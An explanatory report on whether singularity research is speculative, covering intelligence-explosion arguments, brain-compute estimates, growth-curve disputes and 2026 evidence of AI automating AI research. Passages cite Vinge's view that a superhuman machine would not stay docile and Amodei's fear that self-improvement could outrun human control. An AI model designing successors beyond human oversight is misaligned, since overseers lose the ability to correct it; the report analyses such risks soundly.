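# The technological singularity: whether research on it is still speculative

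## What the singularity is and what would make research on it serious

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technological change, driven by machines more intelligent than people, becomes too fast for people to predict or control. In the best-known version, engineers build a machine that is better than they are at building machines. That machine builds a better one, and so on, at a pace nobody can follow. Mathematicians, novelists, futurists and AI researchers have written about the singularity, and they still disagree over whether anyone can study it or only speculate about it, partly because they have used the word for different claims.

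### Where the idea came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, who was a pioneer of computing. In a single sentence, he recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam did not say which of them chose the word or what would cause the change. A page later, he added that von Neumann had foreseen the events leading to the Second World War remarkably well, but had then expected another calamity almost immediately, which never came.

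The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His definition does imply that the machine would be a better designer than people, but it does not determine how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each round would take. Much of the later dispute is about those two quantities.

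The question of whether brain-like hardware matters is as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good thought that designers would have to understand human thought better than they did, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". In passages from his chapter collected on the website organism.earth, he supposed that a computer's pulses might come a million times faster than the brain's, but still judged that the machine would need to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once.

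The name came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni* that compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole. The Long Now Foundation explains the comparison in terms of prediction. Light disappears at a black hole's "event horizon", and at the singularity inside, the known laws of science break down, so forecasting fails. This mattered to Vinge as a novelist, and he wrote that anyone who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

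Ten years later, Vinge gave an argument for the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent themselves, large computer networks that become intelligent together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought the first three depended largely on better computer hardware. To explain why progress would then speed up, he noted that animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines able to run such trials even faster would open a similar gap between themselves and people.

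Vinge distinguished this idea from von Neumann's remark, which he read as being about ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches". He also quoted Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge did not expect such a machine to be docile, and wrote that it would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

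The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) took a broader and more optimistic view in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He described the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expected people to merge with their machines during it. He based this on long-run trends in technology, above all in computing power.

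### Three claims under one name

"Singularity" had come to mean so many things that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) divided the word's users into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of Kurzweil's "accelerating change" school is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. The strong form of the claim adds that this change follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

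Vinge's "event horizon" idea is that a world with beings cleverer than people would differ in kind from anything before, because people have always been the cleverest beings on the planet. The strong version of the claim is that nobody can predict such a world at all. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play as well as it did.

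The "intelligence explosion" is Good's argument, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its advocates. It rests on a feedback loop in which greater intelligence produces better technology for increasing intelligence. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, the process takes off if each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and that it then produces minds far beyond human level before it meets any physical limit.

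The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to 2099, past the arrival of machines cleverer than people. This means predicting what such machines will achieve, which is impossible on the event horizon view. It also means assuming that progress will keep to its old timetable after machines that think at the speed of transistors have replaced human engineers, and on the intelligence explosion view that timetable would be far too slow. Kurzweil made a similar forecast when he wrote that by the end of this century the non-biological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

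Authors mix ideas from the three schools. Vinge used all three in his 1993 paper. He dated the event from the trend in hardware, explained it by a runaway growth of intelligence and held that its aftermath was unknowable. The term also remained ambiguous after Yudkowsky tried to clarify it. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, while describing the transition as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. A listener could test that claim against Kurzweil's definition by asking how fast technology is changing, but on Vinge's definition it would mean that greater-than-human intelligence already exists.

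Below, "intelligence explosion" means a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that capability rises much faster than before. "Recursive self-improvement" means using AI systems to build better AI systems, which then help build better ones, with or without people involved.

### Brains, computers and two kinds of growth

People compare brains with computers throughout the dispute. A neuron, or nerve cell, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike when the combined signals reaching it are strong enough. The spike affects other neurons across junctions called synapses. Kurzweil estimates that a human brain has a hundred trillion of these connections. Each is several million times slower than an electronic circuit, but they all operate at the same time.

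Engineers often measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. In an ordinary computer, the memory and the processor are separate, and data travels between them. A neuromorphic computer has circuits that imitate neurons and synapses, usually by exchanging brief pulses and keeping memory next to computation.

Claiming that a computer has matched the brain requires an estimate of how many operations the brain's activity is equivalent to, because brains don't perform floating-point operations. These estimates have differed enormously. Vinge reported that at a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people assumed. Vinge calculated that, if so, the shortfall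 might be a factor of ten billion. A claimed hardware milestone therefore means little unless readers know which estimate it is based on.

The other distinction concerns growth. In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who sees lily pads on less than 1 percent of the water and goes away for a few weeks. The pads double every few days, so after seven doublings there are 128 times as many, and he returns to find the lake covered. This growth is fast, but the number of pads is still finite on any given date.

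In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. Suppose the pads double in eight days, then in four, then in two, then in one. Any number of these doublings fits inside sixteen days, and on the sixteenth day the formula gives infinity. No lake can hold infinitely many pads, so any real process on a hyperbolic path must leave it before that date. Of the two curves, only the hyperbolic one contains a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil's does not, and he says that growth rates will stay finite and only look vertical to people without enhanced minds.

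### Four questions for judging the research

People who call this research speculative may mean that it is vague, that nobody can test it, or only that it concerns the future. The four questions below were written for this report and are not an established standard. A reader can apply them to any line of research on the singularity.

1. Does it define its claim well enough for two people to agree on whether the claim has come true?
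2. Does it state its mechanism in quantities that someone can measure?
3. Would any observation count against it?
4. Has anyone scored its forecasts against what happened?

These questions test how people do the research, not whether they are right, since a vague hunch can come true even when a careful theory fails.

Good defined his machine in terms of "all the intellectual activities", a demanding standard for which he offered no test. Yudkowsky argued that a definition isn't enough, because a thesis needs premises and a conclusion. He cited an old definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, and objected that nothing follows from it. Later writers have drawn finer distinctions. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions by whether AI must improve only software, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology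 and chip production.

Early work on the singularity offers little that can be measured. Yudkowsky's chain reaction does have a numerical threshold, since the process dies out if each improvement leads to fewer than one further improvement and grows if it leads to more. But he did not say what counts as one improvement, or how to tell whether two are of similar size, so nobody can tell which side of the threshold the world is on.

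Although Vinge has a reputation for prophecy, he described evidence that would count against a singularity. If none was coming, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. That prediction can be checked, but some of the signs he gave that a singularity was coming are much vaguer. One was that radical ideas would spread ever faster, and he conceded that his own impression of this might just come from getting old. He returned to the question in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

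As for scoring, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all published dates, which at least makes it possible to mark them right or wrong.

There are four competing views of the research as a whole. Some argue that computing power has grown so steadily for so long that machines with the capacity of a human brain are foreseeable and deserve study in advance. Others argue that progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems do enough of the work of AI research. Critics of the growth assumptions answer that nobody has shown this feedback to be strong enough to cause such acceleration, given that further advances tend to get harder to find. Critics of the concept go further and argue that "the singularity" is too ill-defined and too close to prophecy to be a subject of research at all.

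## The case from growing computing power

The simplest argument for taking the singularity seriously starts from the price of computation, which has fallen for more than a century, even as engineers replaced one kind of computing machinery with another. A human brain is a physical object that processes a finite amount of information each second. If the price keeps falling, a cheap machine will eventually process as much as a brain does. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every year, a machine at the same price will process about a thousand times as much ten years later. Supporters can start making this argument without a theory of intelligence, but they need the rate at which computing gets cheaper, which anyone can measure, and the brain's processing power, which is much harder to estimate.

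### A century of cheaper computing

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) rated computers by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. By 1940, mechanical and electromechanical calculators were a thousand times faster than a person working by hand. Over the next forty years, the computation available at a given price rose a millionfold as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to integrated circuits. After the Second World War it doubled about every two years, and the doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months by the late 1990s.

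Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found much the same pattern. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He attributed this speedup to what he called the law of accelerating returns, in which engineers use the best products of one stage, such as faster computers, to design the next. Companies also invest more in improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself increases. Kurzweil called the result "double" exponential growth, which is faster than exponential growth but, unlike hyperbolic growth, gives a finite value for every date.

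Kurzweil accepts that any single method of computing eventually reaches its limits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest. He also expected a new method to take over, because integrated circuits were already the fifth in a series of computing technologies. Moravec added that experts had wrongly predicted an end to progress before. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote that heat, stray electrical effects and the wavelength of light would soon prevent further shrinking. Research laboratories already had solutions, and progress sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, at 0.1 micrometres. These episodes suggest that specialists underestimate the alternatives to the methods they know, although an alternative may not always exist.

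An obvious objection in 1998 was that computers had improved enormously since 1960 while AI had not. Moravec replied that AI researchers had hardly benefited because they had bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A typical AI program therefore still ran at about a million instructions per second in 1990, as it had in 1960. After that, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech, read printed text and steer vehicles across the country. Moravec picked the examples himself, but they fit his view that hardware determined how fast AI progressed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought instead that existing computers were already powerful enough. McCarthy believed the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three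 Einsteins.

### Estimating the brain's computation

A brain does not execute instructions, so Moravec looked for a part of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do. He chose the retina, which sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions per second for the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second for the whole brain.

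Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's specialised chips were equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a different fraction would have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds little support. How Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain matters more. He recounts that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ instructions per second. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose tenfold.

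Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its hundred trillion connections. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he put it at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 200 per connection. He used a rounded figure of 10¹⁶ in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In his 2024 book, he reduced the figure to 10¹⁴.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a much more detailed study written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compared this to counting the bricks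 in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough, though a cleverer builder might manage with fewer.

Carlsmith most trusts the method of counting signals. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. This implies that synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks that learning probably fits within the same range, and that the brain's other forms of signalling add comparatively little.

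Carlsmith also revisited the retina, which detects edges and movement but can also anticipate motion and signal when something expected fails to appear. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith gives these numbers little weight, partly because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

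The brain's energy use gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and even an ideal computer with that power supply could perform only about 7 × 10²¹ standard FLOP per second. Matching a brain could in principle take more, because the brain may not work by anything resembling FLOP, but several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

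Communication is another possible guide to the brain's computing power, since processors sit idle if data doesn't reach them. The research group AI Impacts, in *Brain performance in TEPS*, treats a spike crossing a synapse as one message along a link in a network, which engineers already measure in supercomputers. Leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP per second for each message per second, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A looser comparison by Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, pointed to 10¹⁴ or less. Carlsmith did not vet either calculation. Overall, he judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

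The estimates differ by orders of magnitude mainly because people disagree about how much of the brain's detail matters. Moravec's total allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second. He conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time. By contrast, researchers have built a neural network that imitates a single neuron in such detail that modelling a whole brain the same way could need about 10²¹ FLOP per second. The estimates also assume different levels of activity. Kurzweil's older figure gave every connection 200 calculations per second, while Carlsmith assumes each synapse receives at most one spike per second on average.

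### Dividing the machines by the brain

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip in wide use in 2026, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 100,000 of them, a round number for a large AI installation, would have a peak of about 2 × 10²⁰. The table divides both speeds by the brain estimates above, treating an instruction, a calculation and a FLOP as roughly equivalent.

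| Operations per second for one brain | Whose estimate | One chip, in brains | Cluster, in brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end of main range | 200 | 20 million |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec; Kurzweil in 2024 | 20 | 2 million |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 2 | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil in 2005 | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high end of main range | 0.02 | 2,000 |
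| 10²¹ | Carlsmith, under 10 percent chance of needing more | 0.000002 | 0.2 |

Whether a single chip matches the brain's raw computing power depends on which estimate of the brain is used. A B200 has a fifth of the brain's computing power by Kurzweil's 2005 figure and twenty times as much as the brain by his 2024 figure. The cluster exceeds every estimate except the most extreme by a factor of at least 2,000. Moravec forecast that machines would match the brain's raw computing power, and the largest machines probably now do.

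Carlsmith warns, however, that the bottleneck is often memory, and the speed at which data moves in and out of it, rather than arithmetic. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. Engineers who build neuromorphic computers are trying to ease this bottleneck.

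Matching one brain is also a long way from a singularity. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, as much as ten billion human brains on his 2005 figure. As Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) explains, the computing capacity added each year would then be a billion times that of all human brains combined, and Kurzweil chose this as the mark of the singularity. The newsletter points out that he never explains why he chose a billion and not a million or a trillion. The number makes his claim checkable, but nothing in the trend singles out that threshold.

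### Whether the trend has held

Kurzweil's later figures test the law. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in roughly 18 years, or one every 16 months. This growth is extraordinary for any product, but it is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, and double exponential growth should have made it faster. Letters from Prometheus compares his 2005 forecast with his later data and finds that $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing power he had forecast. The data so far fit exponential growth in computing per dollar but contradict the claim that the growth itself keeps accelerating.

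Computing may also be unusual among technologies. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking technologies that fit his law and ignoring many that do not. Passenger transport does not fit the law, because its top speed has barely increased since the first jet airliners about seventy years ago.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, raises a more basic objection. He argues that Kurzweil has mistaken S-curves for exponentials. Something that follows an S-curve, or logistic function, at first grows in proportion to its size, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. The early part looks just like an exponential, so people cannot tell the two apart from a good fit to past data. Kurzweil writes of a "knee" where an exponential curve suddenly shoots upwards. Modis answers that a pure exponential has no knee, because the place where it seems to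 bend depends on the scale of the axes. If the process is logistic, he says, a quantity at the supposed knee can grow only about another hundredfold.

Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so that the chain of S-curves forms one long exponential. The two men therefore disagree about whether a new technology will always take over, and five successive technologies are limited evidence for such a law.

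The pace of growth also determines how much an error in the brain estimates matters. In a discussion published in 2000, Kurzweil said that if his figure for the brain was too low by a factor of a thousand, matching it would take only nine years longer, and a factor of a billion would add only 26 years. At the slower pace of one doubling every 16 months, the delays would be about 13 and 40 years. If growth levels off first, as Modis expects, an error of that size might mean that computers never match the brain. This is less of a concern now that today's clusters have passed most of the estimates.

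### The chart that points to the present

Some of the best-known criticism concerns a different chart, in which Kurzweil extends the law to the whole history of life and technology. The chart plots major events, from the first living cells to the computer, by how long ago they happened and how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and the events fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

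The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil responded by plotting events from lists in 15 other sources, and these also fell close to a straight line. This is a fair answer to the charge that he had chosen events to suit himself.

Kurzweil's use of 15 lists is a much weaker answer to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, who argued that a chart built this way will point to the present whenever someone draws it. If a historian lists events from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, the gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian in 1800 who remembered recent events in more detail than distant ones would have drawn a similar line, ending in 1800. Using 15 lists does not help if everyone who compiled them remembered the past in this way. The AI researcher Jürgen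 Schmidhuber, who had noticed a similar pattern of events converging on the present century, cautioned that differences in how people remember the recent and distant past might be creating an illusion of acceleration.

Critics who count milestones face the same difficulty. In 2021 Modis wrote that the previous twenty years had produced no milestone comparable to the transistor or the internet, although the exponential trend implied five. His count depends on his own judgment of what is important, and he made it before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Charts of computing power per dollar avoid this problem because they use calendar dates and the recorded speeds and prices of machines. The hardware argument therefore doesn't depend on the event chart, which is poor evidence for a singularity.

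### Running a mind and making one

Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised that a computer fast enough to run a mind is useless without the software. In machine learning, developers produce the software by training, which means running a system an enormous number of times and adjusting it along the way. This takes far more computation than using the finished system. Carlsmith cites the image-recognition network ResNet-152, which needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec had allowed for such a gap by imagining factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer in a robot, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every machine.

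The amount of computation needed to train a human-level system is even less certain than the speed of a brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and training takes as many operations as a brain performs in a person's first twenty years, the total is about 6 × 10²³. The cluster described above could perform that many in under an hour at its peak speed. If the training method were a million times less efficient than a human childhood, the same cluster would need about a century. Both estimates apply only if someone has already found a method that works and has the data to train with it. The brain took a very long time to evolve, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to repeat that process.

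Still, training changes the old objection that hardware is useless without software because, as Carlsmith notes, it turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. Cheaper computing therefore makes part of the missing software easier to obtain, which was never true of McCarthy's Newtons and Einsteins.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg answered the software objection in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) by arguing that a delay in software would make an intelligence explosion later but more likely. They reasoned that hardware improves fairly steadily, while progress in software is less predictable and may depend on a long sequence of discoveries that build on one another. If the software comes late, computers will have become cheaper by then. The first human-level program could then run at great speed from the start, and researchers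 would have plenty of cheap machines on which to improve it. Other writers call this surplus of hardware a "computing overhang".

The size of the overhang depends on how developers create the software. If they lack only a clever idea, a long wait for it would leave a lot of computing power ready for sudden use. If they create it by training ever larger systems on the biggest clusters available, they will have been using that power all along. Even then, the cluster that trained a system could afterwards run many copies of it, because training takes far more computation than running a copy. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, the cluster in the table has the arithmetic speed for 200,000 copies at once. The copies' contribution to AI research would depend on how much of that research they could do and how hard the remaining discoveries are to find.

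## The case from AI that improves AI

Some researchers take the singularity seriously because they think a machine skilled at AI research could start the loop of self-improvement that Good described, even without brain-like circuits. Two philosophers later worked out what this loop requires, and AI companies now claim to see it beginning in their own laboratories.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is a machine as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

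1. The equivalence premise: people will create AI before long.
2. The extension premise: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. The amplification premise: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++. Chalmers qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning that something could still prevent it.

He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. Both arguments are meant to show that human-level AI is possible, and neither implies that the first such system will be a copy of a brain.

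The extension premise depends on how engineers build that system. If they use a method they can keep improving, it should eventually produce systems above human level. Not every method can be improved this way. Parents, for example, create human-level intelligence, but they cannot have much cleverer children by getting better at reproduction. An exact copy of a brain might be similarly hard to improve, except by running it faster, so a brain-like design is not obviously the best starting point for an intelligence explosion.

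The amplification premise is Good's step from one better designer to the next, and it produces the explosion. Chalmers recognised that it requires what he called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, capability grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gain instead starts at 10 percent and halves with each generation, every generation still improves on the one before, but capability never rises more than about 21 percent above where it started.

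Chalmers thought denying the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. A journal later published 26 contributions in response, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the thesis. David Thorstad has since argued against this kind of growth assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

Chalmers also defined his time limits loosely, so "before long" could mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Prinz (2013) points out that on these timescales, AI++ would probably not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive. The argument could therefore succeed even if progress were never fast enough to be called an "explosion".

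A commentator for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies heard Chalmers present the argument and complained that he would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that "absent defeaters" excused anything that might go wrong. Chalmers answers part of this complaint in his paper, where he counts as defeaters only things that stop intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. If the systems lack the ability to design better successors, the argument is wrong. But the argument has a deadline of centuries and exceptions for wars and bans, so no observation in the near future could refute it.

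### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, concentrated on speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished a slow takeoff from human-level to far greater intelligence, lasting decades or centuries, from a moderate one lasting months or years and a fast one lasting minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, gives his equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

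Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. The table shows how much the pace of improvement depends on how these two quantities change. The numbers are invented, and the first doubling of capability takes 12 months in every case.

| Who supplies the effort | Recalcitrance each time capability doubles | Months for the first four doublings |
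|---|---|---|
| People, at a fixed level | Stays the same | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| AI, in proportion to its capability | Doubles | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| AI, in proportion to its capability | Stays the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| AI, in proportion to its capability | Halves | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |

A fixed team of people adds the same amount of capability every month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If AI does the work but the problems get harder as fast as the AI gets better, progress is no faster than the team's. If the problems stay equally hard (constant recalcitrance), growth is exponential. In this table, growth is hyperbolic only if the problems get easier (falling recalcitrance), and the formula then reaches infinity after 24 months.

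Bostrom worked through an example with constant recalcitrance in which capability reaches infinity after 18 months. This is possible if effort grows more than proportionally with capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes his warning that recalcitrance would stop being constant near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". He offered the equations only as illustrations, and treated intelligence as a single number only to keep them simple.

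The equation is true almost by definition, because recalcitrance means the effort needed per unit of improvement. People disagree about how effort and recalcitrance will behave. Bostrom expected low recalcitrance because there was a surplus of computing power and a huge stock of human writing that a machine could absorb quickly. Each could speed up progress only once, and developers have already used much of both to train today's systems. The case for a fast takeoff therefore depends mainly on effort, which could grow enormously once AI systems supply most of it.

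### Watching the loop

In 2010 and 2014, supporters had no AI system that did AI research, so they could only reason about one. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, have changed this because they can write and run programs. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), lists small examples of AI partly automating its own development: finding better algorithms for training neural networks, helping write the code for new AI systems, and running experiments to improve AI systems step by step.

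Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, describes one such experiment. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured success by how much of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

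The experiment shows that AI can do a substantial piece of AI research when people set a clear target. Observers disagree about whether this is the start of Good's loop. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the subject in July 2025, and its report says that some observers think such work shows that full automation is on the way. Programmers have long used software to write software, and other observers see the work as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

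Favaro and Clark argue that the difference is how little work is left for people. They report that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. People still have a large advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. They call these skills "research taste", and consider two ways things could go.

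If Claude never acquires it, they still expect "compounding acceleration", because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and each researcher could direct far more of this work than before. But a fixed human share limits the gain. If 5 percent of the work must be done at human speed, automating the rest cannot make the whole more than 20 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which they cite. A twentyfold speedup would be extraordinary, but it could keep growing only if the human share kept shrinking. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

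The other possibility is that research taste improves like any other skill. To test this, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. It rated the best November 2025 model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and the best April 2026 model's 64 percent of the time. But in a second test, on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. The models are getting better at avoiding researchers' mistakes, but these tests do not show that they can match researchers' good decisions.

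Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress could stall, either because the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves or because chips and electricity run short. AI could do most of the work while people continue to set its direction. Or AI could design its own successors without people. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to the second. They consider a stall unlikely because none of the capabilities they measure has levelled off yet. This is weak evidence against an S-curve, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential.

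### What the companies claim, and what they sell

Anthropic has used "recursive self-improvement" in two ways. In June 2026, Favaro and Clark defined it as an AI system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously, and wrote that "we are not there yet". Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that it "is starting to happen" across the industry. Part of the difference between these statements is in the definition, so they do not by themselves show that AI crossed a threshold over the summer.

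Amodei also makes the factual claim that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. He cites accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic. He fears that this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems, and proposes slowing it through outside evaluators working inside the companies, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and international coordination. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further and calls for laws that include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The newsletter writer Michael Parekh, in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

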